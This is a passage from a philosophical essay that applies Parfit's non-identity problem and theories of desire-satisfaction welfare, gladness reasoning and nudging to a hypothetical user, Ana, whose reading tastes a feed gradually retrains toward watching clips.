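Parfit responds to the case of the fourteen-year-old girl by denying that a wrong act must be worse for someone. He proposes that if the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who do live are worse off than those who might have lived instead. The girl's son is worse off than her later child would have been, and this is bad even though it is bad for neither of them. The principle is impersonal because it applies whether or not the same people would exist in both outcomes.

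Parfit supports this view with an example of two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a treatable condition that disables the child. The other would test women before they conceive, and warn those with a different, temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving. Each programme would result in 1,000 healthy children a year instead of 1,000 disabled ones. The pregnancy programme would make the same children healthy, while the other would lead to different children being born. Parfit is inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile.

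Anyone who agrees should say the same about systems that reshape people. Suppose a companion app makes its users miserable, and we could protect either of two groups of 1,000 users. Without protection, both groups would be equally miserable, but the first would remain the same people while the app would turn the second into numerically different people. Both groups deserve protection equally, so a change of identity would not excuse the app.

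Parfit's problem is troubling because the person who exists is worse off than the person who might have existed. In Ana's case the order is reversed, since the viewer's satisfaction is 9 and the reader's is 7. If we measure welfare by satisfaction, the impersonal principle gives no objection to the feed. Someone who treated the principle as a goal would even have a reason to replace readers with more easily contented viewers. But Parfit leaves open what "worse off" means, and often speaks of the quality of life. If a life with long articles is of higher quality whatever Ana thinks of it, the principle counts against the feed. This objection comes entirely from the theory of welfare and holds whether or not she is still the same person.

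Parfit also limits the principle to general duties to benefit people and avoid harming them, and excludes special relations between particular people, such as promising and friendship. If the company promised Ana a feed that would serve the interests she had when she signed up, the principle does not determine whether the company kept that promise.

### Wronging without harming

James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights, and so wrong her, without making her worse off. In one of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right not to be discriminated against. Woodward applies the same reasoning to future people, as in Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who sign a $50,000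 contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not exist without the contract, but the couple still violates the child's right not to be a slave.

Ana might have a right not to have her values reshaped for profit without her permission. If so, the company wronged her, and her 9 doesn't excuse this.

Parfit replied to views like Woodward's that a right has little force if its holder would not regret the violation. We may treat the holder as having waived the right, much as surgeons assume that an unconscious patient consents to an urgent operation. This reply is weaker in Ana's case than in the case of future people, who cannot be consulted because they do not exist yet. In Parfit's own example of a justified injury, a surgeon scars an unconscious patient's face to save his sight, and Parfit adds that the surgeon must not infringe the patient's autonomy. Ana was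 conscious, and the company could have asked her. Whether being glad afterwards could make up for not being asked is a separate question.

A more serious difficulty is that the right seems to forbid too much. Friends, novels and teachers all change people's values without asking. Woodward faces a parallel objection about an enslaved couple who cannot escape and whose child will certainly be a slave. The child's right seems the same as in Kavka's case, but few would condemn the parents. Hallie Liberto suggests that exploitation explains the difference, since Kavka's couple exploit their child by signing the contract and the enslaved parents do not exploit theirs. The company also profits from Ana's new taste, whereas her literature teacher would not. But novelists profit when readers acquire a taste for novels, and nobody thinks this alone wrongs the readers. Exploitation also requires some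 unfairness, such as concealment or a design that takes advantage of tiredness. A feed that ranks its clips openly may avoid both.

Rahul Kumar, in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003), reaches a similar position from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. For Kumar, we wrong someone when we fail to treat her as those principles entitle her to expect, even if we don't leave her worse off. A drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian, for example, has still wronged him. Ana has good reason to reject a principle that lets companies retrain their users' tastes without telling them, because it would leave her no say in what she comes to care about. Users who like being surprised by their own tastes might reject a complete ban on retraining. A rule that requires disclosure and a way to opt out would meet both objections, and a company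 that broke it would wrong Ana however good her evenings were. This account explains more than an appeal to an unexplained right, but it bases her complaint on how the company treated her, not on what she came to want.

Viganò proposes a more definite right, a later self's right to an "open present". Earlier choices must not destroy what the later self would need to pursue whatever principles she turns out to have. Viganò's list includes health, an adequate education, income and the freedom to think critically. A young athlete may train hard, for example, but should also get an education in case she later wants another life. Viganò is writing about what people owe themselves, but one can easily ask the same of a company. The feed has left Ana's present open if she can still follow a long article and could return to reading if she chose, but not if it has ruined her concentration.

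Viganò replies to Andersen that the non-identity problem concerns metaphysical identity, while the theory of the open present concerns only practical agents. This seems too quick, because if the later practical agent would not have existed without the choice, one can restate Andersen's steps about her. A better reply would be that a right to an open present can be violated without making anyone worse off than she would have been, so step 5 never applies.

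### Looser standards of identity

Another response is to deny that the people in Parfit's comparisons are different. Wrigley (2012), in *Harm To Future Persons*, draws on David Lewis's counterpart theory, which interprets claims about what might have happened to someone as claims about what happens to her counterpart, a suitably similar individual in another possible world. The slave child would have been better off without the contract if a counterpart in a world without it, perhaps the free child of the same parents, is better off. An act can then harm someone by making her worse off than she would have been, even when it affects who is conceived.

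In *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, Wolf (2009) argues that identity is vague and that the right standard for it depends on why we are asking. On the strictest standard, Wolf would have been a different person if he had stubbed his toe on the way home. For a will, the description "John and Mitzi's fourth child" may be enough to identify someone. Wolf also argues that genes have no special role in determining identity. If changing someone's DNA made him a new person, hospitals would have to collect payment for gene therapy in advance, because the patient who owed the money would no longer exist after the treatment.

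In one of Wolf's examples, he borrows books from hopeful friends, who become bitter and cynical because he does not return them. He cannot then claim that he owed the books only to the hopeful people and owes nothing to the bitter ones. A company that had changed Ana would be in the same position. It would still be charging her card every month under the contract that the reader signed, so when the viewer complained, it could hardly claim that the reader was somebody else.

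Parfit doubted that this sort of argument could explain what was wrong with the original acts. Even if "the couple's child" would have been better off, it is unclear why that gives this particular child a complaint, since this child would not have existed. This problem is much smaller for Ana. The two Anas share a body and a whole life up to the day the feed began, and Wolf himself distinguishes identity over time, where psychological connection matters, from the case of people who do not exist yet, where there is nothing to connect.

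So Wrigley and Wolf make it possible to compare Ana's actual situation with what it would have been otherwise. But measured by satisfaction, she has gained 2, and Wrigley and Wolf give no reason to score her evenings by her old preferences. For Parfit's boy, the comparison was enough to show harm because the alternative was better than his actual life. Showing that Ana was harmed also requires an argument about welfare.

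### Accepting that nobody is harmed

David Boonin accepts the conclusion that Parfit found impossible: the act was not wrong if the child's life is worth living and no one else suffers. He says this even of the couple who sold their child into slavery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we have the contrary intuition because we confuse these cases with ordinary ones. Low well-being usually means that someone has made a person worse off, and it is hard to keep in mind that here it does not. The encyclopedia replies that philosophers have understood this distinction clearly since Parfit drew it, and still think the acts are wrong.

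Boonin's diagnosis is more convincing about Ana. People who hear that she watches clips every night readily imagine someone tired, lonely and unable to stop, because they have met such people or been one. Ana is none of these things in the case as described, but the picture is hard to put aside. It probably explains some of the feeling that the feed harmed her, but probably not all of it, because someone can imagine Ana rested, sociable and delighted with her clips and still be uneasy that a company decided what would delight her.

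Boonin's reason for denying harm does not apply to Ana. He denies it because the child would otherwise not exist, but Ana would have existed without the feed. Anyone who says that the feed did not harm her has to claim that the satisfaction of her new preferences is the right measure of her welfare, and Parfit's cases do not support that claim. Even if Ana suffered no harm, the company could still have harmed other people. Heyd notes that an act which affects who exists can harm people whose existence does not depend on it, as when someone buries broken glass in a wood and a neighbour's child steps on it. Ana's friends, who see less of her, would likewise have existed without the feed.

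Parfit's boy is more like Ana's liking for clips than like Ana herself, because she would have existed anyway and such a strong liking would not have. That liking gives her evenings a value they could not have had without it. Parfit left open whether causing someone to exist can benefit him. The corresponding question about Ana is whether she benefits when a system creates a desire in her and then satisfies it.

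## Arguments about satisfying a desire one has created

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug to make her life go better. From then on, she wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, though it would become very painful if she had to wait more than an hour. She never has to wait that long, because Parfit keeps her well supplied. The injections are not pleasant or painful either, and she spends the rest of each day as she did before.

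What Parfit calls a summative desire theory gives each satisfied desire a positive number and each unsatisfied desire a negative one, according to its strength, and adds them up. On this kind of theory, the addict has gained. She would rather not be addicted and always regrets it, which counts against the injection. But her regret is mild and her craving is intense, and she satisfies the craving every day, so her total rises. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes her life any better.

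By the same sum, Ana's feed benefits her, since over a hundred evenings her clips come to 900 and the articles would have come to 700. But if satisfying the addict's craving does her no good, perhaps satisfying Ana's new taste does her no good either.

### Adding up desires or comparing whole lives

Parfit shows that we cannot ignore every desire a person would prefer not to have when judging what is bad for her. Someone in agony badly wants the agony to stop, and she would prefer not to have that desire, since without it she would not be in pain. If we ignored the desire, we would have to conclude that her agony is not bad for her.

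Parfit's own remedy is to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict prefers a life without the drug, and she took the morning cravings into account when she formed that preference. On the global theory, the injection therefore makes her life worse.

This remedy does less for Ana. The addict prefers the drug-free life whether or not she gets the injection, whereas Ana may prefer a life of reading while she is a reader and a life of clips once she has changed. Parfit discusses a similar reversal. A man can stay at home with *King Lear* or go to a party, and would never regret either choice. If only the preference he ends up with counted, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. Parfit therefore also counts the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently. If he would be very glad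 to have read *Lear* and only mildly glad to have gone to the party, then *Lear* gives him the better evening. By that rule, if Ana's feelings about her whole life match her feelings about her evenings, the life with clips is better, by 9 to 7. So the global theory counts users as harmed if they go on wishing they had never got hooked, but not if they are pleased.

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, keeps the summative theory but counts only desires for things that genuinely appeal to the person. He excludes desires that are merely behavioural, meaning that the person is disposed to try to get something. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees but has no interest in hearing anything. His desire is merely behavioural, and Heathwood thinks that satisfying it does not benefit him. Parfit's addict may be like him. But if the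 injection genuinely appeals to her each morning and has no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that the drug benefits her. He thinks the word "addict" is misleading here, because the case involves no rising doses, illness or neglected responsibilities, and is closer to introducing someone to a food or hobby that she comes to love.

Heathwood's distinction matters for feeds because, on his theory, a user who scrolls through clips without enthusiasm gains nothing, however many she watches. Experimenters can look for this kind of wanting without liking. But Ana's rating of 9 measures how much she values her evening, so on Heathwood's theory she has benefited. The drug example therefore shows little about her case unless the person taking the drug also loves it, and then it is much less clear that the drug harms that person.

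### Pills that replace a person's aims

Other thought experiments assume that the new desires are wholehearted. The philosopher Richard Arneson supposes that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would instantly remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These new desires are easy to satisfy, so his lifetime satisfaction would rise. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules changes the pill so that Arneson happily and obsessively reads science instead. This removes the suspicion that the pill is bad only because the new pursuits, such as television, are bad. Arneson would still abandon Sam, and many people will still think he should refuse the pill. John Rawls objected that a theory which recommends such trades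 treats people as "bare persons", ready to drop any attachment or loyalty for more satisfaction.

Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, asks whether someone has as much reason to engineer her preferences as to satisfy them. In his example, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests, which she would pass, or swallow a pill that makes her want the job she already has. If only satisfied desires count towards her welfare, and the new desire would be as strong as the old one, the two options seem equally good for her. Dorsey thinks that, for her own sake, she ought to take the tests.

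Faith's pill, like Ana's feed, changes a person's desires until she wants what is already available. But Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, argues that three features of Faith's story bias our judgment. People dislike mind-altering pills, her ambition is an old one, and being an astronaut sounds like a greater achievement. Heathwood gives another example without these features. A man called Riesen has to paint his house white or gray. He now prefers white, but with more thought he would come to prefer gray, and he will be happy with whichever he picks. It would be no mistake for him to go on thinking. Heathwood concludes that changing one's desires to fit the world is just as good for a person as changing the world to fit her desires.

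Ana's story has some of the same bias, since articles sound worthier than clips. If the feed had moved her from articles about history to articles about geology, with the same numbers, it would be harder to feel that she had lost anything. But Riesen changes his mind by thinking, so Heathwood's example also removes the outside influence. That influence may be what people object to in the other cases.

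### Two ways to satisfy more desires

The political philosopher Brian Barry replied to Rawls in 1989 that a desire theory need not recommend these trades. He suggested that someone who values satisfying desires can be in favour of "making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". The slogan copies one from population ethics about making people happy rather than making happy people. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls Barry's view reactive and the opposing view proactive. Others, including St. Jules, call Barry's view preference-affecting.

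On the preference-affecting view, Ana's 9 doesn't count in the feed's favor, because the feed created the desire that the clips satisfy. Only her old preference counts, so the feed's apparent benefit of 2 becomes a harm of 4.

Dietz collects several arguments for the view. One comes from Christoph Fehige, who asks us to imagine painting the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. It is hard to see what we have done for Kate. Another argument is that we try to fit our beliefs to the world and the world to our desires, so changing a desire to match what one already has looks like cheating, just as changing the facts to suit a belief would be. Connie Rosati adds that what is good for a person must suit her. If hypnosis or indoctrination leads someone to care about a thing, the thing doesn't suit her, because she was changed to suit it.

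Other arguments suggest that creating a desire and satisfying it can benefit a person. Introducing a friend to a dish she comes to love seems to benefit her, and someone who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something. If giving a person a desire she can't satisfy harms her, it would be odd if giving her one she can satisfy did nothing for her. Dietz also points out that death seems bad for a newborn baby or a heartbroken lover mainly because of what they would later have come to want. If satisfying new desires doesn't benefit people, it is harder to explain what the baby or the lover would lose by dying.

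### Can a vanished preference be frustrated?

The harm is 4 only if a preference Ana no longer has can still count. A year after the feed began, she spends Tuesday evening watching clips and doesn't miss her articles.

Her old preference may have been about that Tuesday. When the feed began, she may have wanted to still be reading a year later, whatever she had come to like by then. If so, the feed frustrated a desire she had. Parfit gives some support for counting such desires. A parent who wants to have raised his children well would say he wants this to be true even after his death. Parfit argues that if failure is bad for the parent when he never learns of it, it is also bad for him if he is dead.

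But most tastes don't extend into the future in this way. Yu (2022) notes in *Hidden Desires* that someone can want potato chips without wanting to go on wanting them. If Ana wanted articles only for as long as she enjoyed them, the feed cancelled her desire without frustrating it. On the preference-affecting view, this neither benefited nor harmed her.

We could instead count the preference for articles that she would have had on that Tuesday without the feed. But because of the feed, that preference never existed, just as her love of clips would not have existed without it. It would be strange to count a preference she only would have had and ignore the one she has, unless what would have happened without the feed has some special authority. Whether it does is again the problem of choosing a baseline. So the view gives a better reason to deny that the feed benefited Ana than to say it harmed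 her.

### Which desires to leave out

Dietz raises two further difficulties. Suppose someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Buying her the book afterwards benefits her, even if the hypnosis did not. A bystander who knows that the hypnosis is coming and cannot prevent it also benefits her by ordering the book in advance. A preference-affecting theory has to exclude the new desire when judging the hypnotist but count it when judging the bystander. Dietz considers several theories that might do this, and they give very different results when applied to Ana.

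| What counts | Effect of retraining Ana | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only frustrated desires (Fehige) | No benefit; harm only if it frustrated an older desire | A perfectly satisfied life is no better than never being born |
| Only desires with the right sort of cause | No benefit, if a feed is the wrong sort of cause | Tonight's clips do her no good either, though she loves them |
| Only the desires she actually has | Benefit of 5, since she now values clips at 9 and articles at 4 | If the feed had left her alone, the same theory would say that retraining would have cost her 4 |
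| Only the desires she has when we ask | Harm of 4 if we ask before the change; benefit of 5 if we ask after it | Saving for something one will want only later is no benefit now |
| Only desires she would endorse on informed reflection | Depends on whether the reader or the viewer does the reflecting | The viewer may reflect carefully and still love clips |
| Only desires that do not depend on the choice of whoever is judging | The 9 does not count for the company while it is deciding, but counts for everyone else | How well off she is depends on who asks, and when |

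The restriction on causes looks promising because it could distinguish the feed from the literature course. Noggle, in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, observes that most people think satisfying an "alien" desire creates no value. But someone with an alien desire typically does not see it as part of herself and tries to stop it from controlling her, and Ana does not feel this way about her desire for clips.

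Dietz thinks that only the last theory in the table can both fit Barry's idea and give the right answers about the hypnotist and the bystander, but still considers its relativity a serious drawback. In Ana's case the relativity would also produce an odd legal result. While the company is deciding whether to retrain her, it is not allowed to count the satisfaction it would create. A court that hears her complaint a year later has no control over whether the desire exists, so it would have to count the 9 in the company's favour. Ana would have to do the same, even before the retraining, if she could not have stopped the feed.

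### Changing people against their wishes

St. Jules uses the preference-affecting view to explain why manipulation can be worse for someone even when it leaves him more satisfied. If Arneson prefers not to take the pill and somebody forces it on him, St. Jules thinks this is worse for him because it is worse by the attitudes he has or would otherwise have had, and the attitudes the pill gives him cannot make up for that. St. Jules appeals to the Platinum Rule, that we should treat others as they would have us treat them. Arneson would approve after swallowing the pill, but whoever forces it on him is not treating him as he wants to be treated at the time. If we leave him alone, the approving attitudes never exist, so nobody ignores them.

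Arneson might be wrong about what is best for him, as people sometimes are. St. Jules answers that people usually make this mistake by neglecting attitudes they already have or will have anyway, as when someone neglects her future needs. Arneson's attitudes after the pill, by contrast, depend on his taking it.

One could also reply that the pill would be good for Arneson, but that a moral rule forbids forcing it on him. St. Jules asks what purpose the rule serves if it only prevents something better for Arneson. Denying that his satisfaction before the pill can be compared with his satisfaction after it would help him no more than it helps Ana, because without a comparison there is no loss to prevent. Arneson accepts something like this, since he says that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend.

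St. Jules also considers a compromise in which new satisfaction counts only if the gain passes a threshold. With a threshold of 3, Ana's gain of 2 would not be enough. If the feed had made her love clips even more, at 11, the gain would be 4 and retraining her would be better for her. A company could then defend itself by changing its users more thoroughly. St. Jules rejects the compromise for the related reason that it still imposes new attitudes on people when we should listen to the ones they have.

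The argument is most persuasive when it concerns people who object to having their tastes changed. Arneson considers the pill and refuses it, while Ana's tastes changed gradually and nobody asked her. The feed went against her wishes only if she had wishes about her own tastes.

### Hidden desires

Yu argues that people usually have such wishes, and that thought experiments leave them out. Faith probably wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, to avoid changing her mind artificially, and to live a meaningful life. The pill would frustrate these desires, so an ordinary desire theory can already explain why she should refuse it.

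Yu illustrates this with an example in which Faith's desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and her desire to keep that ambition has a strength of 3. If she becomes an astronaut, she satisfies both and scores 8. If she takes the pill, she satisfies a new desire of strength 5 but frustrates the hidden one of strength 3, so she scores 2. If the pill also gives her a desire of strength 3 to have lost her old ambition, her score with the pill rises to 5, still below 8. The options tie only if this counter-desire has a strength of 6, and Yu is willing to accept that Faith should then be neutral as far as her own interests go.

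The same calculation works for Ana. Let *h* be the strength of her desire that no company should remake her tastes. She scores 7 + *h* if left alone and 9 − *h* after the feed, so the feed leaves her worse off if *h* is more than 1. If the feed also makes her glad of the change, with strength *k*, it leaves her worse off only if *k* is less than 2*h* − 2. A feed can outweigh even a strong objection by making her glad enough of the change.

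These sums cover one evening. Over a hundred evenings, the clips gain Ana 200, and a standing desire that counted only once would need a strength of more than 100 to outweigh that. The addict's cravings outweighed her regret in the same way. Yu's approach protects Ana only if her wish to keep her tastes counts again every evening, and a summative theory does not settle whether it should. St. Jules also notes that one can stipulate that Arneson's gains exceed all his losses, including the frustration of any hidden desires.

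Yu thinks a person with no hidden desires should be neutral. A small child who wants chocolate ice cream loses nothing if she comes to want vanilla just as much and gets vanilla. If Ana cared no more than this about her evening reading, the feed would not frustrate any hidden desire.

### Reasons instead of welfare

Dorsey rejects the assumption that a person always has most self-interested reason to do what would leave her best off. He distinguishes her overall level of well-being (her "welfare score") from the ranked list of things that would benefit her if she got them (her "prudential ordering"). On his view, her self-interested reasons come from that list as it is independently of her choice. Being an astronaut is on Faith's list, but staying a pilot would be on it only if she took the pill, so staying a pilot cannot be a reason to take the pill.

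Critics reply that people often have good reason to change what they want. In Yu's examples, someone who has never tried Burmese food has some reason to try it if she would love it, an aspiring violinist with no talent has reason to start wanting to be an engineer, and a man who can't grow any taller has reason to stop wishing he could. Heathwood (2024) adds the case of Steven, who is too depressed to care about the weather and will live in cold Fargo for the rest of his life. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He should obviously take the one that makes him prefer the cold, yet Dorsey's view has trouble explaining why, since he would have that preference only because he took the drug. A preference-affecting theorist can say that the other drug would create a frustrated desire, but must then explain why frustrating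 a created desire counts when satisfying one does not.

Dietz objects to the gap between reasons and welfare. Dorsey says it would be a "terrible tragedy" to swap Olympic ambitions for easy contentment with shuffleboard. But anyone who finds this a tragedy for the athlete presumably thinks it leaves him worse off, whereas Dorsey grants that it may leave him better off. Dietz suggests that reasons to promote well-being might instead compete with reasons to be true to oneself or to respect another person's autonomy.

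On Dorsey's view, a company could not cite Ana's future enjoyment as a reason to retrain her. This would not show that the feed harmed her, because he accepts that satisfying new desires can raise a person's welfare score. He also doubts that every preference matters. He suspects that a preference never represented someone's values if she doesn't care whether she satisfies it or takes a pill to replace it.

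### Schooling, love and acquired tastes

Barry's view has trouble with the literature course because it implies that the student's new love of articles adds nothing, so the course harms her exactly as much as the feed harms Ana. If she enrolled because she wanted to broaden her tastes, the course satisfied a desire she already had. St. Jules makes this point about people who change their own preferences through practice. But many children never ask to learn to read novels. Their teachers can appeal to desires the children will have anyway, such as getting a job or understanding their friends. Those desires justify much of schooling, but not teaching children to enjoy novels, which many teachers would regard as the purpose of assigning them.

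Love is an even harder case for the preference-affecting view. Someone who was content to live alone may fall in love and come to want, above all, to be with one particular person. On this view, her new happiness has no value because it satisfies a desire she didn't have before, and the old plans she abandoned may count against it. Few people in love, and few of their friends, would accept that description.

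A defender might say that she always wanted companionship in some general sense, and that the lover of Burmese food always wanted good meals. By the same reasoning, we would count Ana's desire for enjoyable evenings, which she had before the feed existed. The clips satisfy that desire better than the articles did, so she would gain 2 even on Barry's view. Arneson presumably wanted a happy life too, so this reasoning would also favor taking his pill. He can reply that he loves Sam, not whoever or whatever would make him happiest. Ana can say something similar if reading mattered to her in that way. If it was only a pleasant way to spend an evening, her change of taste is more like the child's switch from chocolate to vanilla.

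## Thought experiments about later approval

The numbers in Ana's case do not show how much reading mattered to her, but someone could ask her. If she is glad a year later that the feed changed her tastes, it may seem presumptuous for anyone else to insist that it harmed her. Parents defend piano lessons by appealing to the child's later approval, and a company could defend a feed the same way.

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) uses "glad" to describe a preference, not a mood. Someone is glad that something happened if, all things considered, she prefers it to what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Ana is glad, in this sense, that she became a viewer instead of staying a reader.

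### Gladness as evidence

In Harman's example, a philosopher is choosing between working on a paper and going to a film one evening. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and she concludes that she should work. The same reasoning can lead to bad conclusions in other cases, even though it looks good here. In Parfit's example, a fourteen-year-old girl can predict that if she has a child now, she will love him and be glad she had him, but she should still wait.

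Harman thinks the girl's later gladness would be reasonable. Once she is a mother, the girl might know that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life with this child because she loves him. But she does not have that reason before he exists.

Harman therefore rejects Reflection for Desires, the principle that you should have a preference now if you can reasonably expect to have it later, it will be reasonable then, and you will be no worse placed to judge. A similar principle about beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. But what someone can reasonably prefer may change as she changes, or as she comes to love different people.

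The philosopher's reasoning works because working on the paper is better, and this one fact explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is therefore evidence that she should work on the paper, though other facts can defeat that evidence. Harman's partial list of defeaters includes cases where the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

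None of these defeaters clearly applies to Ana. She isn't misled about her evenings, and liking clips isn't unreasonable. She can probably still imagine being someone who reads at night, since she did a year ago. The third defeater comes closer to applying to a user who has fallen in love with a companion app, at least if the app counts as someone.

But Harman also rejects the reasoning in a case more like Ana's. Someone is thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind being a little lazy, and she likes her habit of challenging authority. She knows that the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would then value those traits. Many people would consider her later approval a good reason to join, but Harman does not. Ana's opinion of her tastes may likewise have changed along with the tastes.

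Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of retrained users are glad whether or not the retraining harmed them. Learning that Ana is glad should then not change anyone's estimate of whether it harmed her. If instead 95% of unharmed users but only 60% of harmed users are glad, her gladness multiplies the odds that she was unharmed by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If everyone who isn't glad regrets the retraining, regret would be much stronger evidence, since it would multiply the odds of harm by 0.40/0.05, or 8. So surveys of regret may be informative even where surveys of satisfaction are not.

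Ana would also have been glad if the feed had left her alone, since she would have valued her articles at 7 and clips at 3. The strength of her approval in each life is no better as a guide, because it also depends on what she has become attached to. The viewer prefers her own kind of evening by 5 points and the reader by only 4. Harman argues against relying on such comparisons with the example of a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. She should not have the child, even though she would be intensely glad of it if she did and only mildly glad of her prudence if she did not.

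### Approval that the change produced

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks when "you'll be glad I did it" can justify a decision made on someone else's behalf. One of her examples comes from the writer A. J. Liebling. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically, and that people now disapproved of this.

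The father could have predicted this gratitude, but that would not have made it permissible to break the boy's legs. The story shows that later approval does not cancel a harm we can already identify. It is less helpful in Ana's case, because a broken leg is an injury whatever the injured person later thinks of it, and nothing comparable happened to her.

Howard borrows a case from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist forces a treatment such as shock therapy on a patient, causing her to abandon one philosophical belief for another. She later endorses both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thinks her endorsement is irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist was right to treat her. Howard imagines the psychiatrist defending the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it. If asked why she will be glad, he can only answer that he will have treated her. This is a cause of her approval,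 not a reason for it, so the justification is circular. The same objection would apply to a company that defended its feed by pointing to Ana's gratitude.

Howard thinks Rawls draws his conclusion too quickly, because all values have causes. People get theirs from their families, circumstances and relationships, and this does not make their approval worthless. If the treatment simply implanted the patient's approval, that approval does little to justify it. But she may have developed new values over time and be able to give her own reasons for being glad. Ana might likewise say that clips make her laugh and give her something to talk about with her sister. This reply is less reassuring when the system is an assistant, since an assistant that changes someone's tastes can also supply reasons for approving of them.

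It also matters what Ana approves of. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy with the money without thinking the gamble was justified. Similarly, Ana might enjoy her evenings and still object to what the company did.

Howard proposes consulting the person's attitudes in all the relevant possible futures. Predicted gladness justifies a decision if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would also reasonably have regretted the alternative. The philosopher's choice to work on her paper passes this test because she would have regretted going to the film. The clown's father fails it because a son with healthy legs would have been glad to keep them, and the father has reason to suspect that a son with broken legs would be adjusting to his limited options.

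The rule does not always give an answer. Parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have cochlear implants can expect that he will be glad of either choice, and reasonably so. Howard concludes only that the parents have to decide on other grounds, not that both choices are fine. Harman thinks being deaf is worse than being hearing, which gives them such grounds, but Howard doubts that this comparison is so easy to make.

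Ana's case has the same pattern. As a viewer, she is glad that the feed changed her, but if she had remained a reader, she would have been glad that it did not. Her gladness therefore does not justify the company's retraining her, nor does it show that the company harmed her.

Howard's rule supports the student's literature course no better, since without the course she would have been content with her clips. Schools might reply that people sometimes regret not having been taught something, as when an adult wishes her parents had made her keep up the piano. But if a company could show that users it had left alone later wished it had changed their tastes, the rule would support the company too.

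### The "as judged by themselves" test

Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges is a version of "you'll be glad I did it". A nudge is a way of presenting options, such as listing the healthy dishes first, that steers people without removing any choices. In Pettigrew's paraphrase, the test is whether the person would assent afterwards, given unlimited time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no biases or errors in reasoning. She has to be glad that someone nudged her as well as glad of her choice, since some people would rather make their own mistakes. The test is hypothetical, so it doesn't require anyone to meet these impossible conditions.

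The test of later approval works well when people already know what they want. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) gives the example of a heart patient who wants to take his pills and is grateful for text messages that remind him. The test also suits people who struggle with self-control, such as a smoker who wants to quit. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70% said they had a self-control issue. A feed that locked itself at midnight for users who had asked for help getting to bed would easily pass the test.

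Sunstein's test is harder to apply when the nudge creates the preference. In another of his examples, an employer automatically enrols a worker in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. In a parallel world, the employer enrols her in an expensive plan with better cover, and she prefers that one. She would approve of either nudge. Sunstein acknowledges the worry by recalling the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother. He still thinks the test is useful because it rules out nudges that people dislike afterwards. But it gives users little protection against a feed, because its designers have a strong incentive to make users like the result.

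Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test is indeterminate for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They suggest that assessing people's welfare directly might settle such cases, though they see serious questions about whether the outcomes can be compared. This doesn't help much with Ana, because her own judgment was attractive as something we might learn about her welfare from when we could not agree on how to measure it.

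### Asking before and after

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) illustrates the problem with a case called Happy Parent. A woman without children prefers to remain childless. If the government nudged her into adopting, she would bond with the child and be glad she had adopted. The nudge would pass Thaler and Sunstein's test, even though it steered her towards something she did not want and changed what she wanted.

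Asking for approval before the nudge as well as after it would handle these two cases, because the prospective parent and Ana would both say no beforehand. But Pettigrew argues that approval at both times is not enough either. In Unhappy Parent, a case he adapts from Krister Bykvist, someone values a child-free life highly and a life as a parent slightly more. If she adopts, she will come to value her life as a parent very little, and the child-free alternative even less. She would approve of the nudge both before and after, but she would have done better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret.

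A feed could have the same effect. Suppose another user reads articles, which she values at 7, and expects to value clips at 8. She installs a feed that dulls her enjoyment of everything, and ends up valuing clips at 2 and articles at 1. She prefers clips both before and after the change, yet the value she gets from her evenings has fallen from 7 to 2. Her approval shows only which option she ranks higher at the time, not how good her life is, even by her own satisfaction.

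Unhappy Parent is also a problem for Howard's rule. The parent would be glad to have adopted and would have regretted not adopting, so the rule seems to justify the nudge. Harman left open whether there could be cases where someone ought to do something she would reasonably regret. If the child-free person's slight regret is reasonable, this seems to be one.

### Pettigrew's weights

Pettigrew keeps the requirement of approval at both times but changes what counts as approval. He distinguishes a person's local utilities, which measure how much she values an outcome at a particular time, from her global utilities. The global utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of the local utilities her past, present and future selves would assign it if it happened. All of these selves count because she chooses on behalf of them all. A nudge is legitimate if her global utilities favour it both before and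 after the nudge.

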